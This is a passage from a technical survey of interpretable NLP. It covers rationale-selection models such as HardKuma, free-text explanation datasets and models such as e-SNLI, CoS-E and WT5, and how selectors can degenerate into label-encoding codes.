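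Lei and colleagues also tried the method on a task without ratings. On Ask Ubuntu, a website for technical questions, users mark questions that duplicate or resemble earlier ones. The model learned to give similar questions similar vectors, again using only the words that its selector kept. For each of 400 test questions, it then ranked 20 candidates by similarity. Lei and colleagues scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the truly similar questions are near the top.

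The model scored 54.6 using about 12% of the words, compared with 53.0 using the full body of the question. Many question bodies are long and full of irrelevant detail, so leaving most of the text out helped slightly. But the titles alone, which make up about 10% of the words, scored 60.0. The selector had access to the titles, so training missed a better selection of similar length. On the questions used to compare settings during development, the model and the titles scored almost the same (56.1 and 56.5). Some of the words the model chose outside the titles were sensible, such as error messages, which identify a problem precisely but rarely appear in titles.

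### Replacing the coin toss

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) kept the two networks but changed how the selector draws its mask. If $z_t$ could take any value between 0 and 1, a small change in the selector's weights would change $z_t$ slightly, and ordinary gradient descent would work. The predictor would then receive each word's vector multiplied by $z_t$. But a continuous variable between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0, so every word would still reach the predictor, even if its vector were scaled down close to zero.

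Their solution is a random variable that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also fall in between. It is based on the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and whose shape depends on two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$. The selector outputs a pair of these for each word. A draw has three steps, starting from a random number $u$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1:

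$$k = \big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r-l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1,\max(0,t))$$

The first step produces a Kumaraswamy variable $k$. The second stretches it to a range from $l$, slightly below 0, to $r$, slightly above 1. The third clips the result, so values below 0 become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1. The final value $h$ replaces $z_t$. Bastings and colleagues call its distribution HardKuma.

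With $a$ and $b$ both at 0.5 and a range from −0.1 to 1.1, the settings that they use to illustrate the distribution, three draws might go as follows:

| $u$ | $k$ | $t$ | $h$ | Effect on the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | dropped |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 | kept at 57.5% strength |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 | kept in full |

All the randomness is in $u$, which does not depend on the selector, so we can calculate what a slightly different selector output would have produced with the same $u$. In the second row, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.6 would have raised $h$ from 0.575 to 0.643. The training algorithm can trace this change through the predictor to find its effect on the error in the rating. With coin tosses, it has only the total loss for the mask. Wu explains that using the predictor's own gradient provides more information, and that the estimates are less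 noisy in practice. A clipped draw gives no such information about its word, since a small change in $a$ would leave it at 0 or 1.

The probability that a word is dropped completely has a simple formula:

$$P(h=0) = 1 - (1-q^{a})^{b}, \qquad q = \frac{-l}{r-l}$$

In the example, $q$ is 1/12. The formula gives a probability of 15.7% for a zero, and a similar formula gives 20.6% for a one. If the selector output $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$ instead, the probability of a zero would rise to 78% and that of a one would fall below 1%. The expected number of words that the model keeps is the sum, over all words, of 1 minus the probability of a zero. This number can be calculated without sampling random masks, and it changes smoothly with the selector's weights. Bastings and colleagues derived a similar formula for the expected number of breaks.

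They used the first formula to choose in advance how much text the model should keep. In the 2016 model, researchers have to try several values of $\lambda_1$ and see how many words survive. Bastings and colleagues let the penalty adjust itself:

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{\phi,\theta}\ \big[\,\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\,(R-\rho)\,\big]$$

$\phi$ and $\theta$ are the weights of the selector and the predictor, $R$ is the expected share of words kept, and $\rho$ is the target. While $R$ exceeds the target, $\lambda$ grows, which raises the penalty for keeping words. When $R$ falls below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks. For example, if the target is 13% and every word has $a$ and $b$ at 0.5, $R$ is about 84%, so the penalty increases until the selector's outputs change. When they tried the same technique with coin tosses, training became unstable and sometimes ended with the selector keeping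 every word.

On the beer reviews, HardKuma reached a precision of 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for the paper's own version of the 2016 model. Both models kept exactly the intended amount of text. The large improvement for palate suggests that noisy training had limited the older method's precision, at least on that aspect. HardKuma also predicted ratings more accurately when both models kept few words, though the difference shrank as they kept more.

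The second test used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, each labeled on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for the coin-toss model and 47.4% for a network that used every word. The dataset also labels the sentiment of each word, so Bastings and colleagues could check which words the models dropped when they kept about a quarter of the text. Most of the dropped words were neutral, and HardKuma dropped proportionally more neutral words than the coin-toss model did.

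For natural language inference, they applied the method to pairs of words, because the premise and the hypothesis have to be read in relation to each other. They took a network that compares every word of the premise with every word of the hypothesis and used HardKuma draws to switch off most of these comparisons. With only 8.5% of the comparisons active, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.5%. The output is a set of linked word pairs rather than an excerpt that someone could read as a rationale.

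One drawback of HardKuma is that a word highlighted in its rationale may have reached the predictor at much less than full strength. After training, the model no longer makes random draws. For each word, it determines whether 0, 1 or something in between is most likely, and if it is in between, the model multiplies the word's vector by a fraction. Jain and colleagues add that methods of this kind tend to set the vectors of dropped words to zero, which may disrupt training in networks like BERT.

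### What follows from leaving words out

The main argument for this design is that a predictor cannot use words it never receives. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this "certification of exclusion" and describes it as a guarantee that unselected input does not contribute to the prediction. Jain and colleagues make the same claim for a variant with a separately trained selector.

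Attention doesn't guarantee that a prediction depends only on the highly weighted words. A word with a low attention weight still contributes a little. Jain and colleagues also point out that in a recurrent network or in BERT, the vector at the position of "foam" can contain information from any other word in the review, so a high weight on "foam" might reflect information from "smells lovely". A select-then-predict model avoids this problem by removing the unselected words before the predictor processes the text.

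If two reviews produce the same mask and have the same words in the positions it keeps, the predictor outputs the same rating for both. For example, if the model keeps only "flat in the glass, without any foam", replacing "orange peel" with "wet cardboard" cannot change the predicted rating for look unless it changes the mask. This helps people find predictors that rely on irrelevant words. If the classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host" had been the predictor in such a model, those words would have had to appear in the rationale.

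The guarantee covers the content of the dropped words but not necessarily their positions. In the networks that Bastings and colleagues used for sentiment, a dropped word becomes a vector of zeros that still takes up a step in the sequence. The predictor can therefore use the number and positions of the missing words.

The rationale also does not show which of the selected words affected the rating. The predictor might have ignored "in the glass" and "without any foam" and based the rating on "flat" alone.

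The predictor might also give a different rating if it had the whole review. Lei and colleagues wanted rationales to be sufficient, meaning that they would produce the same rating as the full review. But their training compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating, and no part of the model predicts from the full text. Training therefore encourages accurate predictions from the selected words. These will often match what the predictor would give for the full review, but a rationale that leaves out a serious complaint could produce a quite different rating.

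The most important limit is that the guarantee covers only the predictor, not the whole model. The selector reads every word, so a dropped word can still affect the rating by changing which words the predictor receives. If "wet cardboard" caused the selector to drop "flat" and keep "cloudy", the prediction might well change, even though neither rationale would contain a word about the smell. The claim that unselected input doesn't contribute to the prediction is therefore true only for a fixed mask.

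Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, measured how sensitive selectors are to small changes in the text. They trained a coin-toss model and a HardKuma model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time with a word of similar meaning, such as "author" for "writer". People checked 100 of the replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged and that the same rationale would still be adequate for all 91. Among replacements that did not change the predicted label, the selection still changed 22.6% of the time for the coin-toss model and 33.5% for HardKuma.

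Most of these changes affected only one word, so the rationales stayed mostly intact. But with HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes were to words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Zheng and colleagues then showed ten examples of the models' selections to graduate students who knew machine learning, and asked them to match selections to the original and altered versions of new sentences. The students got 45 out of 80 right, about what guessing would achieve. They could not anticipate which words the selector would choose, even though they knew which words the predictor had received.

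The selector learns from the same ratings as the predictor. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, it may in effect settle on a rating first and then choose words that lead the predictor to that rating, so that the real sequence is predict, select, predict. In the extreme case, which researchers call degeneration, the chosen words signal the label without being evidence for it. But the problem can also arise when the words look reasonable. A selector might infer a low rating for a beer's appearance from the tone of the entire review and keep "flat" because that word reliably leads the predictor to a low rating. A selector that only gathered the evidence about appearance and left the rating to the predictor would produce the same rationale.

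## 2016 to 2020: Models that write explanations learned from people

In the example of the mother and daughter, the highlighted words were not enough to justify the label. Highlights can also leave unclear what a model has learned. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that highlights "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors" to justify the label "entailment". The model may have learned that a woman is a person, or it may have wrongly learned that a person is a woman, and the highlights would be the same in both cases. The highlights also don't show that "woman" goes with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors".

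Sometimes the reason for an answer is not in the text. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "the city government denied the protesters a permit because they feared violence", where a model has to work out that "they" means the government. The reason is that governments sometimes fear violence from protesters, and no selection of words from the sentence states this.

Researchers therefore trained networks to write the reason as a new sentence. This meant giving up the main guarantee of select-then-predict models, because a network that writes an explanation normally reads the entire input.

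### Birds and algebra

In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) trained a network to name the species of a bird in a photograph and give a reason, such as the bird's long white neck and red eye. They distinguished introspection, which describes how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because users can understand it without knowing computer vision, so their system was not meant to show how the network recognised the bird.

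The network first predicts the species, then writes a sentence word by word from the image and the predicted species. It was trained on photographs of 200 species, with five sentences per photograph. People had written these sentences as descriptions, so many would fit several species. To favour distinctive features, Hendricks and colleagues rewarded each generated sentence during training by the probability that a separate classifier, given only the sentence, assigned to the right species. They used REINFORCE, as Lei and colleagues did, to train the network with this reward.

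Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for 91 photographs. The full system had the best average rank, 2.78, where 1 is best. A version that received only the name of the species, and wrote the same sentence for every photograph of it, came second at 2.92. When the researchers gave the full system the wrong species, "painted bunting", for a photograph of a cliff swallow, its sentence mentioned colours that were not in the picture. The label can evidently influence which features the system gives as evidence for it.

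In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) instead used text as the working that leads to an answer. They gathered about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with worked solutions. One problem is to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. The solution is to count the possible pairs of cards (1,326) and the pairs of kings (6), then divide 6 by 1,326 to get 1/221.

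Their model generates a small program. Each instruction either writes a word or performs a calculation, such as counting combinations, and later instructions can use the results. The training data contained human solutions but not the programs, so during training the model had to search for instructions that would produce each next word of the solution. Without the solutions, the search had to find a long series of hidden steps from the problem to the answer, and it failed.

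The model solved 36.4% of 250 test problems, compared with about 20% for ordinary text generators, the rate expected from guessing among five options. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations. Ling and colleagues considered its text more faithful than explanations written after a decision, because the answer comes out of the working. Their argument is convincing when the model matches a calculated number to one of the options. But the last step only had to produce a letter from A to E, and the model could apparently do that without calculating anything.

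### How people wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues collected far more explanations, and did so outside mathematics. They gave 6,325 Mechanical Turk workers a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and asked them to explain why the label was correct. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a sentence that used at least half of those words along with others, because a good explanation has to state how the highlighted words are linked. Checks in the browser blocked very short answers and copies of the premise or hypothesis.

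Workers who wrote explanations for the e-SNLI dataset were asked to make them understandable on their own. For example, "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women." For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was missing from the premise, while one reason was enough for neutral and contradiction.

Some workers used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair and explains nothing. Camburu and colleagues compiled a list of these templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of the dataset that closely matched one. One of the paper's sample explanations, that a man leaning over a truck "implies that he is touching it", is also close to a template. They also graded 1,000 explanations by hand, giving partial credit to those that included only some of the required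 reasons. The final error rate was 9.62% overall, with 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several reasons or repeated the hypothesis.

The workers had the label before they wrote anything, so their explanations justify an answer that someone else had supplied rather than record how anyone decided on it. A network that imitates these explanations learns to justify supplied answers too.

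### Predicting first or explaining first

Camburu and colleagues tried both orders. Their self-rationalizing model predicts the label first. A recurrent network turns the premise into a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into a vector $v$, and the model combines them into a longer vector:

$$f = [\,u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u\odot v\,]$$

The last two parts contain the differences and the products of the corresponding numbers in $u$ and $v$. A classifier predicts the label from $f$. Another recurrent network, the decoder, writes the explanation from $f$, starting with the label as its first word. This is the correct label during training and the classifier's prediction afterwards.

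The model learns both tasks together by minimising a joint loss:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Each part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct output. If the correct label had a probability of 0.8, the label loss is 0.22. The explanation loss is much larger because it is a sum over words. The trained model had a perplexity of 10.58, meaning it was about as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 10.58 equally likely words. This corresponds to a loss of 2.36 per word, or 23.6 for a ten-word explanation. Camburu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on the validation data. The explanation loss never adjusts the classifier's own weights, so it affects the label only through the network that produces $u$ and $v$.

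In this design the explanation cannot influence the label, because the classifier never receives it. In one example, the premise described three young men in hoods standing in a street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis was that they pose for a picture. The model wrongly chose "neutral" and explained that being in the middle of a street doesn't mean they are posing. This explanation would have been reasonable if the men had not been facing the camera.

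In the explain-then-predict pipeline, one network writes an explanation without receiving a label, and a separately trained network then predicts the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues also built a version with attention, which lets the decoder look back at individual words of the premise and hypothesis. They graded each model's explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

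| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.01% | – |
| Predict, then explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain, then predict | 81.59% | 49.80% |
| Explain, then predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

When the model wrote explanations after its predictions, accuracy fell very little, but only about a third of the explanations were correct, even counting only the 80 pairs the model labeled correctly. Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by more than two points but produced much better explanations.

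The two models also differed in ways other than order. Camburu and colleagues chose settings for label accuracy in the predict-first model and for explanation quality in the pipeline, and they tried attention only in the pipeline. The samples were also small. With 80 pairs, a rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 10 points in each direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 34.68% and 64.27%, but it might explain part of the apparent benefit of attention. The grading was strict, too. One explanation got no credit because it described firemen as "putting out of" a subway station instead of coming out of it.

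Another experiment tested whether a network could produce explanations by relying on accidental patterns in the hypotheses. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to predict labels and another to write explanations, each using only the hypothesis. On the same 100 pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, while the second network's explanations earned a total of 6.83 points. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu concludes from this that a model deserves more trust if both its labels and its explanations are correct.

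The experiment shows that a network can rarely write a correct explanation without reading the premise, which is unsurprising because most explanations mention something in the premise. But a model that reads the premise to write its explanation could still ignore it when choosing a label, like the imagined model that relied on the word "sleeping".

The predict-first model's labels were also much more accurate than its explanations when Camburu and colleagues tested it, without further training, on MultiNLI, an inference dataset with many genres of written and spoken English. It labelled 57.16% of the pairs correctly, well above chance. But among the correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100, only 1.92% of the explanations were correct, which fits one success in 52. Most of the others were nonsense or off topic. The classifier had learned something that partly carried over to new genres,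 but the decoder rarely produced a correct explanation. On SICK-E, another inference dataset, 30.64% of the explanations for correctly labelled pairs were correct.

### What the wording gives away

The pipeline, which generated an explanation and then predicted the label from it, was feasible because the human explanations in the dataset contained almost everything needed to determine the label. When Camburu and colleagues trained a network on the explanations alone, it predicted 96.83% of the labels correctly, compared with 84% for a network given the premise and hypothesis instead.

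But the same explanation can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park". Camburu and colleagues give this example and note that an annotator could also explain the contradiction by writing that there "cannot be no person in the park" if a woman is there. That wording expresses the same fact but reveals that the label is contradiction.

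The high accuracy may therefore come largely from wording. Annotators tended to write "implies" for entailment, "doesn't mean" for neutral pairs and "cannot" for contradictions, and the templates on Camburu and colleagues' list follow the same pattern. A network can learn these associations without following the reasoning. In the pipeline, the network that writes the explanation has to choose one of these phrases, and that choice largely determines the label. The explanation may then only reflect a decision that the network made in some unknown way while reading the full input, much as a selector can settle on a rating before choosing its words. Researchers call this label leakage, because the wording of the explanation gives away the label, and they later developed ways to measure it.

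Camburu and colleagues were more optimistic, writing that when the pipeline predicts a correct label, there is better reason to trust that it does so for the right reasons. This is true of the network that predicts the label, because it sees only the explanation, but it doesn't follow for the pipeline as a whole.

### Explanations for commonsense questions

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected explanations for multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, an existing dataset. One question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A worker wrote the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The resulting dataset, CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), covers about 8,600 questions with three choices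 each, and about 11,000 in a later, harder version with five choices.

The workers again received the correct answer, and each question got only one explanation. Browser checks required workers to highlight some text and write at least four words, and Rajani and colleagues replaced explanations that only stated which option was correct. Many bad explanations remained. For a question about what people fill with ink to print, the correct answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications". Narang and colleagues later asked crowd workers whether the human explanations supported the correct answers. A majority of the five raters said yes for 78% of the e-SNLI explanations in a sample of 100, but for only 16% of those from CoS-E.

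The accompanying model, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), has two parts. GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, learns to write an explanation when given the question and its answer choices, followed by the words "commonsense says". BERT then scores each choice using both the question and the explanation. Because BERT sees the question, it can choose an answer without using the explanation, unlike the classifier in the e-SNLI pipeline, which has to predict the label from the explanation alone.

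| Model | Three choices, validation | Three choices, test | Five choices, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, previous best | – | 54.8% | – |
| BERT without explanations | 63.8% | – | 56.7% |
| BERT, human explanations in training only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| CAGE | 72.6% | 64.7% | 55.7% |

On questions with three answer choices, CAGE beat the previous best by about ten points on the test set. The fairer comparison is with the same BERT model on the validation set, where the generated explanations added nearly nine points. But with five choices, CAGE did slightly worse than BERT without explanations. Rajani and colleagues found nothing obviously wrong with the generated text. When a question asked where to keep spare linens near your socks, the explanation included the right answer, the dresser drawer, but BERT chose a different one. They suspected that just adding the explanation to the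 input did not draw enough attention to its useful part.

Rajani and colleagues found some direct evidence that explanations affected the answers. When they rewrote the explanations for 50 questions to make them misleading, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. For a question about what buying products can lead to when a couple has financial trouble, they changed "being able to use" to "buying more will alleviate stress". The result shows that BERT used the explanations, but it doesn't show how GPT produced them. A similar test wouldn't be possible with the predict-first e-SNLI model, since its classifier doesn't receive an explanation.

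Rajani and colleagues also had GPT write explanations after receiving an answer, by ending the prompt with the answer and the word "because". These explanations were often identical to those written before an answer, or differed only in word order. When people saw an explanation and the choices but not the question, they picked the expected answer 42% of the time with either kind of explanation. Only an explanation written before the answer can affect it, but a reader would have had trouble telling from the text which came first.

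Given the human explanations, people in this test picked the right answer 52% of the time. A BERT model trained on the same kind of input got 84.5%. The two figures may not be fully comparable, since the people were crowd workers who had no training and may have been careless. But such a large gap suggests that BERT had learned patterns in how annotators write about correct answers, in addition to whatever reasons they gave.

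### Why word overlap is a poor score

Grading explanations by hand is slow, so researchers also used automatic scores from machine translation. The most common, BLEU, calculates the share of a text's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occurs in a reference text written by a person. It combines these shares and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference.

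One human explanation reads "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." Deleting "not" in both places reverses the meaning, but the altered sentence still scores about 46 out of 100. "The woman might be a babysitter" is a good explanation for the same pair of sentences, but it scores 0 because the only word it shares with the human explanation is "woman".

Camburu and colleagues had three human explanations for each test pair. The third explanation had a BLEU score of 22.51 against the other two. The predict-first model's explanations scored 22.40, although only about a third of them were correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task. The problem is worse on CoS-E, where some explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote themselves scored 0.51 against the ones in the dataset.

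In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) argues that free-text explanations are hard to score automatically because an inference problem limits how people explain it much less than a sentence limits how people translate it. In e-SNLI's development data, the longest explanation for each pair averages about 18 words and the shortest about 9. Abzianidze argues that accurate automatic scoring would require replacing free text with structured explanations such as proofs. Highlights are easy to compare, but he thinks they leave out too much to count as full explanations.

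Later studies found weak links between overlap scores and human ratings. *e-ViL* (2021) compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of 3,566 generated explanations for questions about images. The highest correlation was 0.293, and on one dataset BLEU had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU matched people's judgements of grammar fairly well, but that people approved of a noticeable share of low-scoring explanations. *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) found that networks trained on a few examples with formulaic explanations reached BLEU scores above 90 in the easiest condition, but that adding the explanations made their classifications worse.

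Some newer scores compare meaning instead of exact words. One of them, BLEURT, is a network trained to imitate human ratings. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) cites earlier work reporting that BLEURT follows people's judgements of explanations more closely than BLEU does. But even a score that imitated human ratings perfectly would measure only plausibility and wouldn't show how a model chose its label.

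### Explanation as ordinary text output

The models described so far needed special parts for classifying and explaining. Narang and colleagues avoided this by using T5, a large network that Google had trained on web text to turn one piece of text into another. T5 has no separate classifier and produces a label by writing the word. Narang and colleagues put "explain" at the start of the input and trained the network to write an explanation after the label, for example "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They called the model WT5, short for "Why, T5?".

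WT5 is a self-rationalizing model that writes the label first and then the explanation. It writes a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the input and everything written so far, so the explanation depends on the label as well as the input. Training examples include the word "explain" in the input only when they come with an explanation, so the same network can learn from examples with and without explanations.

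The largest version, with 11 billion adjustable weights, labelled 92.3% of the e-SNLI test pairs correctly. Its explanations had a BLEU score of 33.7, compared with 22.5 when one person's explanations were scored against another's. Crowd workers judged that 90% of the model's explanations supported the predicted label, compared with 78% of the human ones. On CoS-E, they judged that 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones did so. Narang and colleagues doubted that the model's explanations were better than the ones they wrote themselves. They attributed its high BLEU scores to its having learned accidental features of how annotators write.

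WT5 needed few human explanations. With only 100, along with all the labels, it got a higher BLEU score on e-SNLI than Camburu and colleagues' best model had with more than half a million. On CoS-E, its explanations were about as good after 100 examples as after the full set. Extractive rationales required much more data. On film reviews, the overlap with human highlights fell almost to zero as the number of annotated reviews approached 100. T5 could already write fluent English, so it probably had to learn little more than the style of an explanation, whereas copying the right passages from a long review was a new skill.

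WT5 also did much better than the 2018 model on MultiNLI. Narang and colleagues trained it on explanations from e-SNLI and labels from both e-SNLI and MultiNLI. Raters accepted 82% of its MultiNLI explanations, compared with 1.92% for the 2018 model. The comparison is not exact, because the 2018 model had no MultiNLI labels to learn from and its graders were probably stricter.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used a smaller T5 to compare the two orders again. They trained a label predictor on human explanations and then gave it generated ones. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, the predictor recovered the right answer from 62.00% of a self-rationalizing model's explanations, but from only 53.47% of those by a network trained to explain without labels. On e-SNLI the difference was just over one point. They argue that a network must implicitly predict an answer before it can explain one, and that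 it does this badly if it was not trained on answers.

They also questioned whether an explanation should have to be sufficient on its own. With human explanations for the five-choice questions, a network answered 68.63% correctly from the explanation alone and 80.84% when it also received the question. On e-SNLI, where workers had been told to write self-contained explanations, adding the sentence pair raised accuracy only from 97.67% to 98.72%. "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable reply to someone who has asked the question. But a pipeline that hides the question from the predictor changes the task.

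These results favoured self-rationalizing models, which became the most common design for free-text explanations. But Narang and colleagues had warned in their conclusion that WT5 could "just make up" a reasonable-sounding explanation instead of accurately describing how it reached its prediction. Their human raters could not have detected this, because they saw only the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and judged whether the explanation supported the label.

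## 2019 to 2024: Selections that reveal the label without showing evidence

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of degeneration. Suppose a selector keeps only the first word of a text when the label is negative, and only the last word when it is positive. For the invented beer review, which is negative about the beer's appearance, the rationale would be "Pours". A predictor can get every label right by checking which end of the text the word came from. The rationale is therefore sufficient, and only one word long, even though "Pours" gives no reason to dislike how the beer looks.

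The 2016 training method allows this. The selector reads the whole review, and training rewards any choice of words that helps the predictor, even a code for the label. The predictor trains on the same selections, so it can learn the code as it develops. The penalties for length and breaks favour a one-word code over a longer phrase that shows evidence. With the settings of Lei and colleagues, the penalty for one word is at most $\lambda_1 + 2\lambda_2 = 5\lambda_1$, while the penalty for "without any foam" is $7\lambda_1$.

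The example works only if the predictor can tell where a word came from. Zheng and colleagues describe a code that works without this information, in which the selector keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one, so the predictor only has to count. They also describe a version that is much harder to notice. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and predicts the label, and the selector then keeps the three most positive or most negative words, depending on that prediction. These words would look like a sensible rationale, although the classifier had made the decision before anything was selected. A single network could learn to imitate both the classifier and the selector, and the result would look like any other select-then-predict model.

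These are thought experiments, but Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a code is the best available solution when the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many input positions as labels, and the predictor can tell which positions the selector kept. If training also penalises every additional selection, the best jointly trained model never keeps more than one word or pixel, because its position is enough to identify the label.

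A similar argument applies when the label is uncertain, because the selector can signal a probability. A 145-word review has 10,586 possible masks that select at most two words, so the selector could signal that many levels of confidence. However, the proof concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find.

### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues looked for degeneration in the 2016 model, using only the parts of beer reviews that describe appearance. They replaced the ratings with two labels and penalised selections with more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The model tended to select colour words. One positive review praised a dark beer for its huge tan head and thick lacing (the foam left on the glass), but the model selected "dark-brown/black color".

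Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour. Yu and colleagues therefore suspected that the selector was using some colour words to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". They also noted that the model classified only 76.4% of the reviews correctly, compared with 82.3% for a network that read all the words. A code that two networks develop on the training reviews may not work well on new ones.

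This is suggestive but not conclusive. Drinkers may give some colours better ratings, in which case the model relied on a real but spurious cue in the text rather than a code. Telling these apart would require checking whether a colour word predicts the label better when the selector has chosen it than when it merely occurs in the review, which Yu and colleagues did not do. The strict length limits and the switch to two labels may also have encouraged the behaviour. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues' version of the 2016 model had a precision of 90.1% when trained on numerical ratings and 86.1% when trained on two labels.

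### A third player

In the example with "Pours", all the real evidence remains in the discarded text. Yu and colleagues therefore made comprehensiveness a condition of training. They added a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the discarded words alone. The selector has to help the original predictor and hinder the new one. Its cost is

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_g \max(0,\; L_{\text{pred}} - L_{\text{comp}} + h) + \lambda_s L_{\text{length}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{breaks}}$$

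Here $L_{\text{pred}}$ and $L_{\text{comp}}$ are the losses of the two predictors, which are high when their predictions are poor. The margin $h$ is how much worse the complement predictor should do. The last two terms are zero unless the rationale exceeds fixed limits on length and number of breaks. The $\lambda$s set the weight of each penalty.

Suppose $h$ is 0.5. If the selector keeps only "Pours", both predictors can be accurate, with losses of perhaps 0.05 each, so the second term adds $0.5\lambda_g$. If the selector keeps "cloudy", "flat in the glass" and "without any foam", the complement predictor can only guess between two equally likely labels. Its loss is then 0.69, and the second term falls to zero.

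Carton, Mei and Resnick had independently proposed a similar arrangement in *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) for finding personal attacks in social media posts. They wanted to find all the relevant words, whereas Yu and colleagues wanted to prevent degeneration.

Yu and colleagues proved that a selection minimizes the training objective if it is sufficient, comprehensive by the margin $h$, and within the limits on length and breaks. The proof shows that each term of the objective reaches its minimum when the corresponding condition holds, assuming both predictors are powerful enough to extract all the information about the label from the words they receive. The theorem is useful only if such a selection exists. If a review repeats its complaints, a short rationale will leave some of the evidence in the unselected text. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the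 best selection.

Even a selection that meets all the conditions might contain a code. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could keep all the real evidence and still add its cue of one or two words at the start. The predictor could then use only the cue, and the real evidence would make the problem harder to notice. This method might fail if discarded words leave gaps, because the complement predictor could get the same cue from the gap at the start. A code based on which words the selector chooses, rather than where they are, would probably be harder to detect.

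### Giving the selector a label

The 2016 selector chooses words without any input indicating which label they should support. Yu and colleagues thought this might explain some of its poor choices, so they also tried a selector they called introspective. A separate classifier predicts the label from the full review, and the selector receives this prediction along with the review.

They tested both changes on full beer reviews, where the models kept about 10% of the words, and on the shorter reviews about appearance, where the models kept about eight words. For the shorter reviews, they also measured how accurately a network could predict the label from the discarded words.

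| Model | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision | Short reviews: accuracy | Short reviews: accuracy from discarded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 82.05% | 86.14% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 model with third player | 83.45% | 86.54% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective selector | 87.10% | 68.37% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective selector with third player | 86.16% | 85.67% | 85.3% | 73.6% |

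The introspective selector made the model nearly as accurate as a network that read everything (87.59% on the full reviews and 87.1% on the short ones), but its precision was much lower. Once the selector has an accurate label, it only needs to pass that label on, so training gives it less pressure to select evidence. One review called a beer cloudy and "pretty gross" and said it had no head or lacing. The selector kept a full stop, "looks", and two instances of "no".

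The words the selector discarded gave 85.8% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for the words left over after a random selection. The selector had therefore left out slightly more useful evidence than random choice would, yet its own rationales gave 87.0% accuracy. This is much stronger evidence of degeneration than the colour words. Nobody had trained the selector to use a code, but giving it a label made it easy to develop one.

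The third player restored most of the lost precision and reduced accuracy only slightly. It helped the 2016 model less, at least with such short rationales. When the models kept 20% of the words in the full reviews, the third player raised the share of relevant words that the 2016 model found from 80.0% to 85.2%.

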